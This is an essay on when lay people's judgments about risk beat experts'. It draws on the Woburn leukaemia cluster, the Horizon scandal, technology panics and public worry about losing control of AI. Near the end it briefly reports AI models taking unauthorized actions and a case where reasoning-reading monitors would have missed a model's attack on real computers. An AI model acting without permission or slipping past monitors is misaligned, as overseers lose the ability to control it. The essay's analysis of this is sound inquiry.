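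Researchers had false hopes too. One of their candidates, suramin, stopped HIV from killing cells in the laboratory, but they learned from a trial that it was dangerous. It appeared to cause adrenal failure in several patients and may have hastened some deaths. AZT, which in 1987 became the first AIDS drug approved in the United States, came from the National Cancer Institute's systematic testing of compounds that drug companies already had.

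Although patients could see that people were cheating in trials, they couldn't easily tell whether a drug worked. A person who felt better after taking ribavirin couldn't know how they would have felt without it. Martin Delaney, who smuggled ribavirin and founded the treatment group Project Inform, argued that trying an unproven drug was better than dying without trying anything. He could have been right even if the drug was useless, because he was judging which risks a dying person should be free to take.

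### The Woburn leukaemia cluster

Woburn, Massachusetts, is a community of about 35,000 people near Boston. The city opened wells G and H in 1964 and 1968. According to *Stalking Woburn's mystery killer*, a local reporter's account, residents complained about the smell and taste of the water almost immediately. The city added chlorine, but the complaints continued.

When doctors diagnosed leukaemia in Anne Anderson's young son Jimmy, a neighbour told her that two children around the corner also had it. She suspected the water or the air. Officials dismissed her concerns, since nobody knew what caused the disease and a few cases close together could be chance. Her minister, Bruce Young, also thought she was being hasty. Her husband asked Young to talk her out of the idea, and Young began collecting information, hoping to disprove it.

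In October 1979 Anderson and Young put a notice in a local newspaper inviting families of children with leukaemia to come to Young's church. They plotted the cases on a map and found eight in ten years within about half a mile of Anderson's home. Young calculated that the expected number was 0.8 in fifteen years. A specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital saw the figures and asked the federal Center for Disease Control to investigate.

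In *Popular Epidemiology and Toxic Waste Contamination*, the sociologist Phil Brown (1992) uses the term "popular epidemiology" for residents looking for patterns of disease themselves and getting specialists to help explain them. He examines how lay people and professionals differ over what counts as good data and how statistically significant a result has to be. Parents may reasonably want a well closed on evidence that a scientific journal would reject, because a child could die while they wait for more. That risk is a reason to act early, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

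The residents chose the half-mile area on their map after seeing where the cases were, which can make a chance cluster look meaningful. Counting cases in the whole town avoids this problem. *A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (2002) reports 21 cases over seventeen years, compared with an expected 5.52. If cases occurred independently at the normal rate, the chance of at least 21 would be about one in 2.5 million. Even across 20,000 similar towns, the chance of finding at least one such excess would be less than 1%. That chance would be higher if the search also covered many diseases and periods, but the residents were very probably right that something other than luck was involved.

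It is less certain that the water was the cause. Tests in 1979 found industrial solvents in wells G and H, and the city closed both. In *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn*, Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986) then found that leukaemia was more common among children with access to the water. MacMahon warned in a published response, *Comment*, that the paper was two separate studies, one of leukaemia and one of other health problems, linked only by an imprecise estimate of who had received the water.

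The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) used a better model of where the water had gone and compared children who had leukaemia with similar children who did not. The odds of leukaemia were 8.33 times as high for children whose mothers could have drunk the contaminated water while pregnant. But with only 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data were compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to a very large increase.

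The researchers also found a statistically significant increase in risk with the amount of contaminated water that had reached the mother's home during pregnancy. They found no link with the water a child could have drunk after birth. Outside reviewers thought the draft conclusions might have been too strong for so few cases. After 1986, leukaemia in Woburn returned to its normal rate, and eight years in a row passed without a new case. The closure of the wells may explain this, but a cluster that arose by chance would probably have ended too.

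The evidence that the water had caused birth defects proved weaker. *Modeled exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the occurrence of birth defects* recounts that the 1986 study found an increase in certain defects among exposed children. A follow-up study found that defects were about as common before the wells closed as afterwards. Its investigators attributed the higher numbers in Woburn to differences in how Woburn and the comparison area identified cases.

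### The Post Office and Horizon

In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supported by Fujitsu, in all its British branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, began to find that Horizon showed more money than they had in the till. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable and made them pay the difference. It prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting.

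Sub-postmasters balanced their accounts regularly, so they could compare Horizon's figures with the cash they held. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the Post Office helpline's instructions. But sub-postmasters could not examine the software, and the helpline told many of them that nobody else had the problem.

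A sub-postmaster accused of theft has a reason to blame the computer whether or not it is at fault, so one such complaint is weak evidence. Similar complaints from many people who had never met were much stronger evidence. Reports from people who had called the helpline before anyone accused them were also much stronger evidence, since a thief has little reason to draw attention to missing money.

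The Post Office trusted Horizon partly because it handled an enormous number of transactions correctly. But a highly reliable system can still cause many of the disputed cases. If a software fault created a false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and theft created a real one equally often, the software would get 99.99% of accounts right but cause half of the shortfalls.

About 550 former sub-postmasters took the Post Office to court, and in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. Computer Weekly reports that the expert witnesses agreed on much of the evidence of bugs. The judge criticised the Post Office's "institutional obstinacy" and, according to the Law Gazette, compared its position to maintaining that the earth is flat. In 2025 a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir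 Wyn Williams concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors.

The sub-postmasters were right about Horizon, though the software was not to blame in every case. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions but upheld three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's figures. Some sub-postmasters also believed the helpline and wrongly blamed themselves or their staff for shortfalls that the software had created.

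### When lay people were right

The same people could be right about one thing and wrong about another, so comparing their claims is more useful than asking whether each group was trustworthy.

| Lay claim | Could they observe it repeatedly? | Would they soon find out if they were wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced hill sheep will lose condition | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Horizon shows false shortfalls | Yes | Often, by checking the cash and receipts | Right |
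| Strict trial rules make patients cheat or stay away | Yes | Yes, by talking to patients | Right |
| Woburn has too much childhood leukaemia | Partly, by counting cases | No | Right |
| The well water caused the leukaemia | No | No | Plausible but unproven |
| The caesium came from Sellafield | No | No | Partly right at most |
| Ribavirin will help people with AIDS | Only without a proper comparison | No | Wrong |

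Lay people did best when they reported something they had seen many times, where they would quickly have noticed a mistake. They did worse when they inferred a hidden cause from what they had seen. Experts also judge best when they get quick feedback, and nobody has had such feedback on loss of control of AI.

The successful claims were also specific enough to test. Anyone could check whether fenced sheep lost condition or whether a till held the amount shown on its screen. If the farmers had said only that scientists didn't understand the countryside, no experiment could have shown whether they were right.

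All four groups also had a great deal to lose, which gave them a reason to keep looking after officials had dismissed them. But a personal stake can distort judgement. Parents of a sick child badly want an explanation, and people with a fatal illness badly want a drug to work. A personal stake is therefore a better reason to investigate a claim than to believe it.

The experts often relied on general knowledge that didn't fit the case. They applied findings about clay to peat, and designed trials as if patients would follow the rules. Some also had an interest in the answer. If Horizon was unreliable, the Post Office had wrongly taken money from its sub-postmasters and helped to convict innocent people. Experts with an interest may still be right, but their reassurance is weaker evidence because they might have given it whether or not it was true.

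Lay people noticed that something was wrong, but they often needed specialists to find out what it was, and specialists did much of the work of settling the disputes. Epidemiologists measured the excess of leukaemia in Woburn, and computing experts identified the bugs in Horizon.

### Were they really lay people?

Some scholars of expertise object that the lay people in these cases were unrecognised specialists, so the cases are little evidence of the wisdom of the public at large. The objection is particularly strong for the sheep farmers. Wynne himself writes of their "specialist knowledge". They were lay people on radioactive caesium but experts on hill sheep, and when they warned that the fences would ruin the experiment, they knew more about that question than the scientists did. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* observes that researchers seem to treat Wynne's case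 as a model for studying lay knowledge, and questions whether it supports his broader claims about social identity.

The leading AIDS activists became experts by studying. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the scientific words he needed to know, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he thought Harrington later became an important contributor. Epstein reports that the movement became divided between "lay expert" activists and "lay lay" ones. The research establishment listened mainly to those who had learned its scientific vocabulary.

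Anne Anderson is a better example of an ordinary person who noticed a danger. But even she knew how many children near her home had leukaemia, which most Americans did not. A national poll about Woburn's water would have added nothing to what she knew, and asking the British public whether fenced sheep lose condition would not have helped either.

People without local knowledge can also side with an institution that is wrong. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, of stealing money that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed as missing. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021. Most of the British public paid little attention to the scandal until a television drama about it aired in January 2024, more than four years after the High Court ruled on Horizon.

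These cases therefore show that people can know important things without formal qualifications, but not that a belief is more likely to be true because most of the public holds it. The cases are also well known partly because the lay side was right, so we can't use them to estimate how often lay people are right when they disagree with experts.

### A checklist for lay claims

The following questions help in judging a claim that lay people make against expert opinion:

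1. **What exactly do they claim?** Separate what people have seen from their explanation of it, and judge the two separately.
2. **How often have they seen it?** Someone who has dealt with a thing for years usually has better evidence than someone who has heard about it, but only on the parts they can observe.
3. **Would they have found out if they were wrong?** Look for earlier judgements of the same kind that had clear and quick results.
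4. **Would they say the same thing if it were false?** Consider what they could gain from it, and whether they said it before they had a reason to.
5. **How many independent reports are there?** Find out whether people noticed the problem separately or heard about it from each other. If someone asked for reports, find out how many people had nothing to report.
6. **What is the expert view based on?** Measurements of the case in dispute are better evidence than a rule drawn from other cases. Check whether the experts would lose money, reputation or legal protection by admitting a mistake.
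7. **What test could settle it?** Find out whether anyone without an interest in the result has carried out the test. If an institution could easily run it or release the data but refuses, trust its reassurances less.
8. **Which part of the claim has the evidence confirmed?** Believe that part, and don't assume that the same people are right about everything else.

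## False alarms, missed dangers and the overall record

People remember some cases because laypeople turned out to be right, but no number of these cases can show how much weight public worry deserves. To learn whether worry tracks danger, researchers also have to count the times people feared something safe, stayed calm about something harmful, or stayed calm about something safe.

### The four-cell count

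This table uses invented numbers for 100 new technologies, 20 of which turned out to be seriously harmful.

| | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Most people worried | 12 | 32 |
| Most people stayed calm | 8 | 48 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

People worried about 12 of the 20 harmful technologies (60%) and 32 of the 80 safe ones (40%). Worry therefore multiplies the odds of danger by a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and calm multiplies them by 40/60, or about 0.67.

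A book about lay successes would contain only the 12, and a book about public panics only the 32, so neither would be enough to calculate the ratio. The same 12 successes would give a ratio of 6 if people had worried about only 8 of the safe technologies, and a ratio of 1 if they had worried about 48, in which case their worry would be no evidence of danger.

Safe things that nobody feared are the hardest to count, because hardly anyone writes about them, but including them can greatly change the result. Suppose we add 400 safe, unfeared products such as zips and ballpoint pens. People then feared 32 of 480 safe technologies, or 6.7%, and the ratio rises from 1.5 to 9, even though their judgments of the original 100 haven't changed. So the answer depends on what we compare AI with. Technologies that somebody had publicly called disastrous are a better comparison than zips, and people probably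 fear a much larger share of those even when they are safe.

### False alarms

In 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in The Lancet about 12 children, suggesting a link between autism and the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Science reporters paid it little attention at first. *A dangerous balancing act* describes how anti-vaccine activists then offered the story to general reporters. By 2000, a tenth of all British science stories were about MMR, and general reporters wrote more than 80% of them.

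MMR vaccination had exceeded 90% nationally before the scare, and *Parents' champions vs. vested interests* reports that it fell as low as 58% in some parts of the country. The national rate fell to a low of about 81% in 2003–4 and did not return to 90% until 2011, according to *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom*, which attributes large measles outbreaks in 2012–13 to the children who had missed the vaccine. The alarm was false. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* cites Danish research on 657,461 children that found no link between the vaccine and autism, and it calls Wakefield's study fraudulent. The Lancet retracted that study in 2010.

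Even at the low point, about four in five British children got the MMR vaccine. In a May 2026 poll of American adults by KFF, a health research organisation, 66% had heard the claim that MMR vaccines cause autism, but only 36% of parents thought it definitely or probably true (KFF, 2026). If a false alarm requires most people to be worried, the MMR scare may not count as one, although it left many children unprotected. Anyone who fills in the four cells has to decide how much worry counts as alarm, and a different threshold gives a different ratio. For older cases, it is often too late to find out how many people were worried. *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR* notes that American polls on MMR safety were scarce just after the 1998 paper appeared and almost non-existent before it.

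In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 57% of American adults thought genetically modified (GM) food was generally unsafe to eat, while 88% of the scientists it surveyed thought it was safe. Two years later, a review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Campaigners had opposed GM crops for years, but alarm in Britain grew after a biochemist, Árpád Pusztai, said on television in 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory.

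The fear that power lines cause childhood leukaemia also began with researchers. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer had more often lived near high-current wires. Mazur sides with the sceptics in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, arguing that research does not support a noticeable increase in leukaemia. But later studies found a weak association at unusually high exposures. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that, if power-line fields were the cause, they would account for between 0.2% and 5% of cases worldwide. The alarm was therefore exaggerated, but nobody has shown that it was entirely false.

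Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, critics warned that its particle collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They included the German chemist Otto Rössler and two men who sued in Hawaii to stop the project. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. The collider has run for years without harming anyone. Newspapers covered the fear widely, but that doesn't show how many readers shared it.

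People with scientific training helped to start all four alarms, and some members of the public believed them even though most specialists disagreed. These cases therefore count against the public's ability to choose between experts. They are less relevant when a large share of specialists are giving the warning.

### Missed dangers

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1987 experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* compares this ranking with Roper polls from about the same time, in which the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and put chemical waste and water pollution first. The agency later estimated that radon kills about 21,000 Americans a year, most of them smokers. Radon has none of the features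 that make people dread a hazard, since it is natural, invisible and found at home, and no company is to blame for it.

The public was also slow to recognise the danger of cigarettes. Large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but only about four in ten Americans told Gallup in 1954 that smoking was a cause. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General declared that it was, 42% of American adults still smoked. A later Surgeon General's report estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. Smokers had a habit to defend, and tobacco companies paid for research and advertising that made the evidence look doubtful. Public calm, like public worry, can therefore have causes unrelated to the size of the risk.

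A poll about leaded petrol might have recorded a true alarm in 1924 but a missed danger in 1950. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, newspapers called the new fuel "loony gas", and several places banned it. Two years later an expert committee found no good grounds for a ban, and the fuel stayed on sale for decades. Scientists revived the alarm in the 1960s, and governments eventually phased the fuel out because it was damaging children's brains.

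Radon and tobacco show that public calm can be poor evidence of safety. But we can't use them to estimate how often the public misses a danger, because they, like the cases where laypeople were right, are famous for how they turned out.

### Claims that governments overreacted

Critics of regulation have compiled long lists of false alarms, and two researchers have checked them. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, about dangers that governments had been slow to act on. Its editors also asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction.

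A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | GM organisms |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | MMR vaccine |
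| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

The most harmful of the four was the American swine flu programme of 1976. A new strain infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died, and scientists thought it resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection, some of them died as a result, and the epidemic never came. The other three were food irradiation, a corn disease that officials wrongly expected to ruin a second harvest, and saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.

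The study examined regulatory decisions, not public fears, so its 4 false alarms in 88 cases (about 5%) don't show how often the public is wrongly alarmed. In all four, scientists or officials gave the government its reason to act. With saccharin, the public was calmer than the regulators and turned out to be right. When the government proposed a ban, consumers protested and Congress blocked it. The MMR scare was a false alarm among the public, but the study did not count it because no government stopped recommending the vaccine. The 88 cases also came from critics' complaints, so they are not a representative sample even of regulation.

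Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and his colleagues called risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of cause. Such methods could count nonexistent risks as real, which would explain why so few false alarms turned up. Hansen and Tickner's standard for safety was also very hard to meet. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had been able to list only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

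Hansen and Tickner reply to such doubts that they published their criteria so that others could repeat the exercise. They also suspect that some industries accuse others of overreacting as a deliberate strategy. Their strongest evidence is the group of 28, which includes asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer. Even if Cox is right about many of these, people have often been too quick to call a warning a false alarm. This is especially likely when the warning succeeds. Governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and someone who sees only that the harm was avoided could easily think there had never been much danger.

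### Technology panics

Historians of technology have found the same kinds of worry recurring for centuries. *Innovation and Its Enemies* (Juma, 2016) examines resistance to coffee, printing, margarine, farm machinery, electricity, refrigerated food, recorded music, GM crops and GM salmon. Juma argues that concerns about health and morals often hide economic ones. In an interview with The Conversation, *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, he said that people "resist loss", whether of income, identity, worldview or power. American opponents of margarine, for instance, used tax and labelling laws to keep it off the market.

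If Juma is right, the loudest opponents may be more worried about their own position than about the danger they describe. An ice merchant would have warned customers about refrigerated food whether or not it was safe, so his warning would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. But self-interest explains worry about jobs better than worry about loss of control, because most survey respondents who fear for human survival aren't protecting a business that competes with AI. Juma also chose technologies that people had resisted, so his cases can't show how often people accept new things without complaint. He also didn't think the history justified ignoring concern about AI, whose rapid advance he called largely unprecedented.

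*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) concentrates on media and children. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and she compared them with alcoholics. Parents today might be pleased if a child listened to a radio play. Orben describes a cycle in which a new technology spreads, people start to worry about it, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory to carry over from earlier technologies, and before they finish, public attention has moved to a newer technology.

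A 2023 study, *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, fits this pattern. People were less likely to believe that a technology corrupts the young if they had grown up with it. Someone born ten years later would worry about different technologies, even though each would be just as harmful or harmless as before. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade, as privacy worries did after the first portable cameras appeared.

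This history makes it more likely that people would worry about AI even if it were safe, but it is hard to tell how much more likely. In Orben's cycle, a panic ends when people move on to the next technology, which can happen before anyone has established whether the old one was harmful, so a worry that fades was not necessarily a false alarm. Whether radio plays overexcite children is also a very different question from whether engineers can shut down a machine. People who were wrong about new media could still be right to fear an engineering hazard, such as a reactor with no containment building.

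### Testing whether alarm predicts harm

A proper test of public intuitions about technology would start from a list of technologies drawn up by someone who didn't know how they turned out. Researchers would use polls from the time to sort them by whether the public was worried, and judges who hadn't seen the polls would decide which ones did serious harm. The sociologist Allan Mazur carried out part of such a test. He took an earlier researcher's list of 31 public alarms about technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged them against decades of later evidence. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources, reports that 18 of the 31 proved valid.

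Mazur then looked for early signs that distinguished true alarms from false ones. Alarms that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those that came from a government official or a citizens' group. Alarms were also more likely to be true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health threats. The volume of news coverage made no difference, and alarms that journalists or their sources had hyped were as likely to be true as the rest.

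This last result is the most relevant to public worry about AI. News coverage differs from public opinion, but heavily covered alarms probably worried more people. If so, anyone who already knew what the warning was and who had given it would have learned little more from the extent of the worry. With only 31 cases, though, Mazur could easily have missed a modest effect.

Mazur's rules also have exceptions. By those rules, readers should have doubted Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which warned about the pesticide DDT in 1962 and was one of the most important environmental warnings of the century. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her book came soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

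Even the count of 18 and 13 depends on who judges the cases. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as claiming that mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG were false alarms, but they class both as real risks. Moving those two would change the count to 20 real risks and 11 false alarms.

### The range of likelihood ratios

Mazur studied only alarms, so his data cover just the "worried" row of the table. His figures give odds of 18 to 13, or about 1.4 to 1, that an alarm was justified. To get a likelihood ratio, one has to divide these by the odds, before anyone raised an alarm, that a comparable technology was harmful. Nobody knows those earlier odds, and the table shows how much the ratio depends on them.

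| Assumed share of comparable technologies that were harmful | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Two in three | 0.7 |
| One in two | 1.4 |
| One in five | 5.5 |
| One in ten | 12.5 |

A ratio below 1 would mean that the public was more likely to fear safe technologies than harmful ones. That seems unlikely in general, since lay ratings of familiar hazards rose with the number of deaths, though imperfectly. The highest figure also seems too high for public worry, because many of Mazur's alarms came from scientists, whose warnings were more reliable. It also assumes that only one in ten technologies was harmful, which means counting technologies that are more like ballpoint pens than AI.

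For someone who knows only that most people fear a technology, a likelihood ratio anywhere from 1 to about 5 is reasonable. A ratio of 1 would leave a 5% estimated probability of danger unchanged, and a ratio of 5 would raise it to 21%. Someone who also knows which specialists gave the warning, and why, should use a much narrower range. Mazur's result on news coverage suggests a ratio close to 1. Allowing for some independent judgement among the public might raise it to 2, which would turn 5% into 9.5%. The upper limits of 5 and 2 are judgements rather than measurements, and a reader who thinks the public is better at choosing between experts could defend somewhat higher ones.

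### Why extinction has no track record

If a technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it in the table's harmful column. Nobody can therefore use the table to calculate a likelihood ratio for claims that a technology will kill everyone.

Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong or has not yet come due. Anyone alive to check the record would find this, even if humanity had been very lucky. During the Second World War, physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it could not. If they had been wrong, nobody would have been alive to include the case in a history of missed dangers.

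Physicists found a partial way round this problem for the Large Hadron Collider. The Earth's survival was imperfect evidence that cosmic-ray collisions are harmless, because nobody would be here to consider the question if they had destroyed the planet. So physicists also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that cosmic rays strike too. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, those stars should have disappeared, and astronomers on Earth could have observed their absence. There is no comparable evidence for advanced AI, because we know of no other civilisations that have built it.

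Researchers could at least start a record for smaller dangers. They could draw up a fixed list of AI products and uses now, ask the public which ones it fears, and have independent judges assess the harm ten years later. The list would have to include uses that nobody expects to cause trouble.

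## Which claims about AI lay people are placed to judge

Nobody can check how accurately the public predicts human extinction. But the worry about losing control of AI combines several smaller claims, and lay people have relevant experience of some of them.

| Claim | What it takes to judge it | What lay people have |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will become very capable | Knowledge of how fast they are improving and what could slow them down | Experience of released systems, but not of unreleased ones |
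| They may pursue aims their makers did not intend | Knowledge of how training works, and access for testing | Experience of odd behaviour in everyday use |
| Their makers will deploy them anyway | Knowledge of how companies behave under competition | Long general experience, few inside facts |
| Institutions will fail to stop them | Knowledge of regulators, courts and company safety teams | General experience, few details |
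| The result could be irreversible | Knowledge of whether people could still switch off or contain a system | Very little |

For people to lose control in this way, all five claims have to be true. The probability of that is the product of five probabilities, each estimated assuming the claims above it in the table are true. Suppose someone puts them at 90%, 30%, 80%, 50% and 40%, which multiply to about 4.3%. If that person then listens to the public and raises the chance of deployment from 80% to 95% and the chance that institutions fail from 50% to 75%, the product rises to about 7.7%.

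With the other original numbers unchanged, lowering the 30% for unintended aims to 3% makes the total about 0.4%, and raising it to 90% makes the total about 13%. So even if lay people are good judges of companies and regulators, the total can depend much more on a claim they need technical help to judge.

### What kind of knowledge each claim takes

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans offer a way to decide who is competent to judge what. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do a kind of work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the work fluently with the people who do it. They return to the origins of interactional expertise in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015). Collins had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and learned to talk with them about their work although he could not have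 done it himself.

On this account, Wynne's hill farmers had contributory expertise in keeping sheep, and the AIDS activists who learned the language of clinical trials had gained interactional expertise. Collins and Evans also want to separate expertise from political rights, so a person may be entitled to a say in a decision without special knowledge of it. They note that their theory sometimes supports more public involvement in technical decisions and sometimes less.

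A programmer who works with an AI system every day has expertise in using it, but not in training it or testing it for hidden aims. Following the news about AI doesn't give anyone interactional expertise, which requires long conversation with specialists. Most people therefore have neither kind of expertise on unintended aims and irreversibility.

Lay people are at less of a disadvantage when judging claims about companies and regulators. Collins and Evans also recognise a ubiquitous expertise, which people get just by living in a society. It includes a fair idea of what employers do when a deadline is close. AI researchers have no special training in this. A machine-learning engineer is also a lay person when judging whether a regulator will stand up to a rich company, and an industrial accident investigator may know much more.

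### How a novice can judge the experts

When people can't judge a technical claim themselves, they can still try to judge the experts who make it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and considers five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their past record.

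Goldman argues that an expert's track record is especially useful because a novice can sometimes check it without understanding the theory. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. AI specialists have made many smaller predictions that people can check in this way, but none of these specialists has a track record on loss of control.

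Arguments help novices less. They can notice that one debater keeps answering the other's objections, but a quick talker may do this as well as a good scientist. Conflicts of interest don't settle whom to believe when both sides have them, since people who work at AI companies may profit from playing down the danger and people who write books about it may profit from playing it up.

Counting heads can mislead because, as Goldman and Barnett both argue, followers who would have agreed with anything a guru said add nothing to the guru's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is true in general. Either way, a novice who counts signatures on an open letter about AI needs some idea of how many signatories thought the question through.

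Anderson (2011), also a philosopher, is more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She accepts that ordinary citizens cannot assess complex research directly, but argues that they can assess whether trustworthy experts agree, by looking at whether the people speaking are qualified, honest and responsive to criticism. For global warming, she finds this easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web. Yet surveys showed that public opinion lagged behind the scientific consensus, so people who could have judged the experts well often did not.

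Deferring to specialists is harder with AI, because they disagree about how likely loss of control is. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* endorses Goldman's view that a novice has little hope of settling a technical dispute directly, but it also questions whether the usual alternatives reliably lead to better justified beliefs. A novice who finds that qualified, apparently honest people disagree may have to stay unsure.

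A lay person can still learn from what opposing sides agree on. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Anthropic sells such models and would gain from reassuring its customers, yet it too describes reliable testing for dangerous behaviour as an unsolved problem. When a critic and a manufacturer with different interests both admit this, a lay person can reasonably believe it, and has equal reason to distrust confident reassurance and confident predictions of disaster.

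### Whether companies will cut corners

The best case for trusting lay people on deployment is that it depends on how people behave under pressure. They don't need to understand neural networks to see that a company with an impatient investor and a fast competitor will be tempted to release a product early. They have also seen institutions protect themselves, as the Post Office did over Horizon. Specialists can overlook these motives because they spend their time on the technical problem, or because they know and like the people in charge.

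However, people expect companies to cut corners in every industry, including the ones that turn out to be safe. Competing airlines have obvious reasons to save money on maintenance, but flying is very safe because crashes are public, investigators publish the causes, and regulators can ground aircraft. Safety depends on how strong the checks are in a particular industry, and most people know little about the checks on AI.

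Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and some cybersecurity tests after its models acted without permission. OpenAI had also paused some work over safety. Anyone who had predicted that the companies would never stop for safety was wrong. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an outside estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in the autumn as a year earlier. A cynical lay person who expected a short pause followed by faster development would have been fairly accurate. The estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic became less careful as it sped up.

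The estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusually wide access to Anthropic, but outsiders can check only part of its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. An outside specialist who reads the published version is therefore in much the same position as an interested lay person when judging what happens inside the company. People inside know more, but outsiders have most reason to question their judgement.

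Lay people are probably right that at least one of several competing companies will sometimes put speed ahead of safety. A poll showing that they believe this adds little, since almost everybody already knows that companies sometimes cut corners. Lay people are much less able to judge whether a company will neglect safety badly enough to lose control of a system.

### Whether anything cleverer than its makers is hard to control

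Critch's Uber drivers reasoned that a machine cleverer than people could outsmart them. This argument is so simple that it is easy to accept or dismiss too quickly. It could rest on an insight about control, an analogy from humans and animals, or a projection of human motives onto machines.

Supervisors can only stop what they notice, and one who understands less than the worker may miss a bad decision or accept a bad excuse. Anthropic reported a small version of this problem in September 2026, after testing whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught one of its models attacking real computers. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the attack, because they would have concluded from it that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack. The example shows the difficulty whether or not the model was plotting.

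The usual analogy is with animals. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide to do with the forest. But gorillas did not build people, whereas developers choose what an AI system trains on, run thousands of copies of it in tests, and can go back to an earlier version. Other analogies are more reassuring. Patients employ surgeons who know far more than they do, and a chess program that beats every human player doesn't resist being closed.

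None of these comparisons settles the matter. The surgeon has a licence to lose and shares most of the patient's values. The chess program is superhuman only at chess and can't act outside the game. "Cleverer than us" is too broad, because it covers many things that are easy to control. The common-sense argument has to be about a system that is better than people at a wide range of tasks, including getting round restrictions, and that can act for long periods without supervision.

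Critics say people project human motives onto machines, imagining that a machine would want power or fear death because people do. Evolution gave humans those motives, and developers don't have to build them into a machine. Hanson's remark about prejudice against metal minds makes a similar criticism, and the robots of *The Terminator* are a good example of the mistake.

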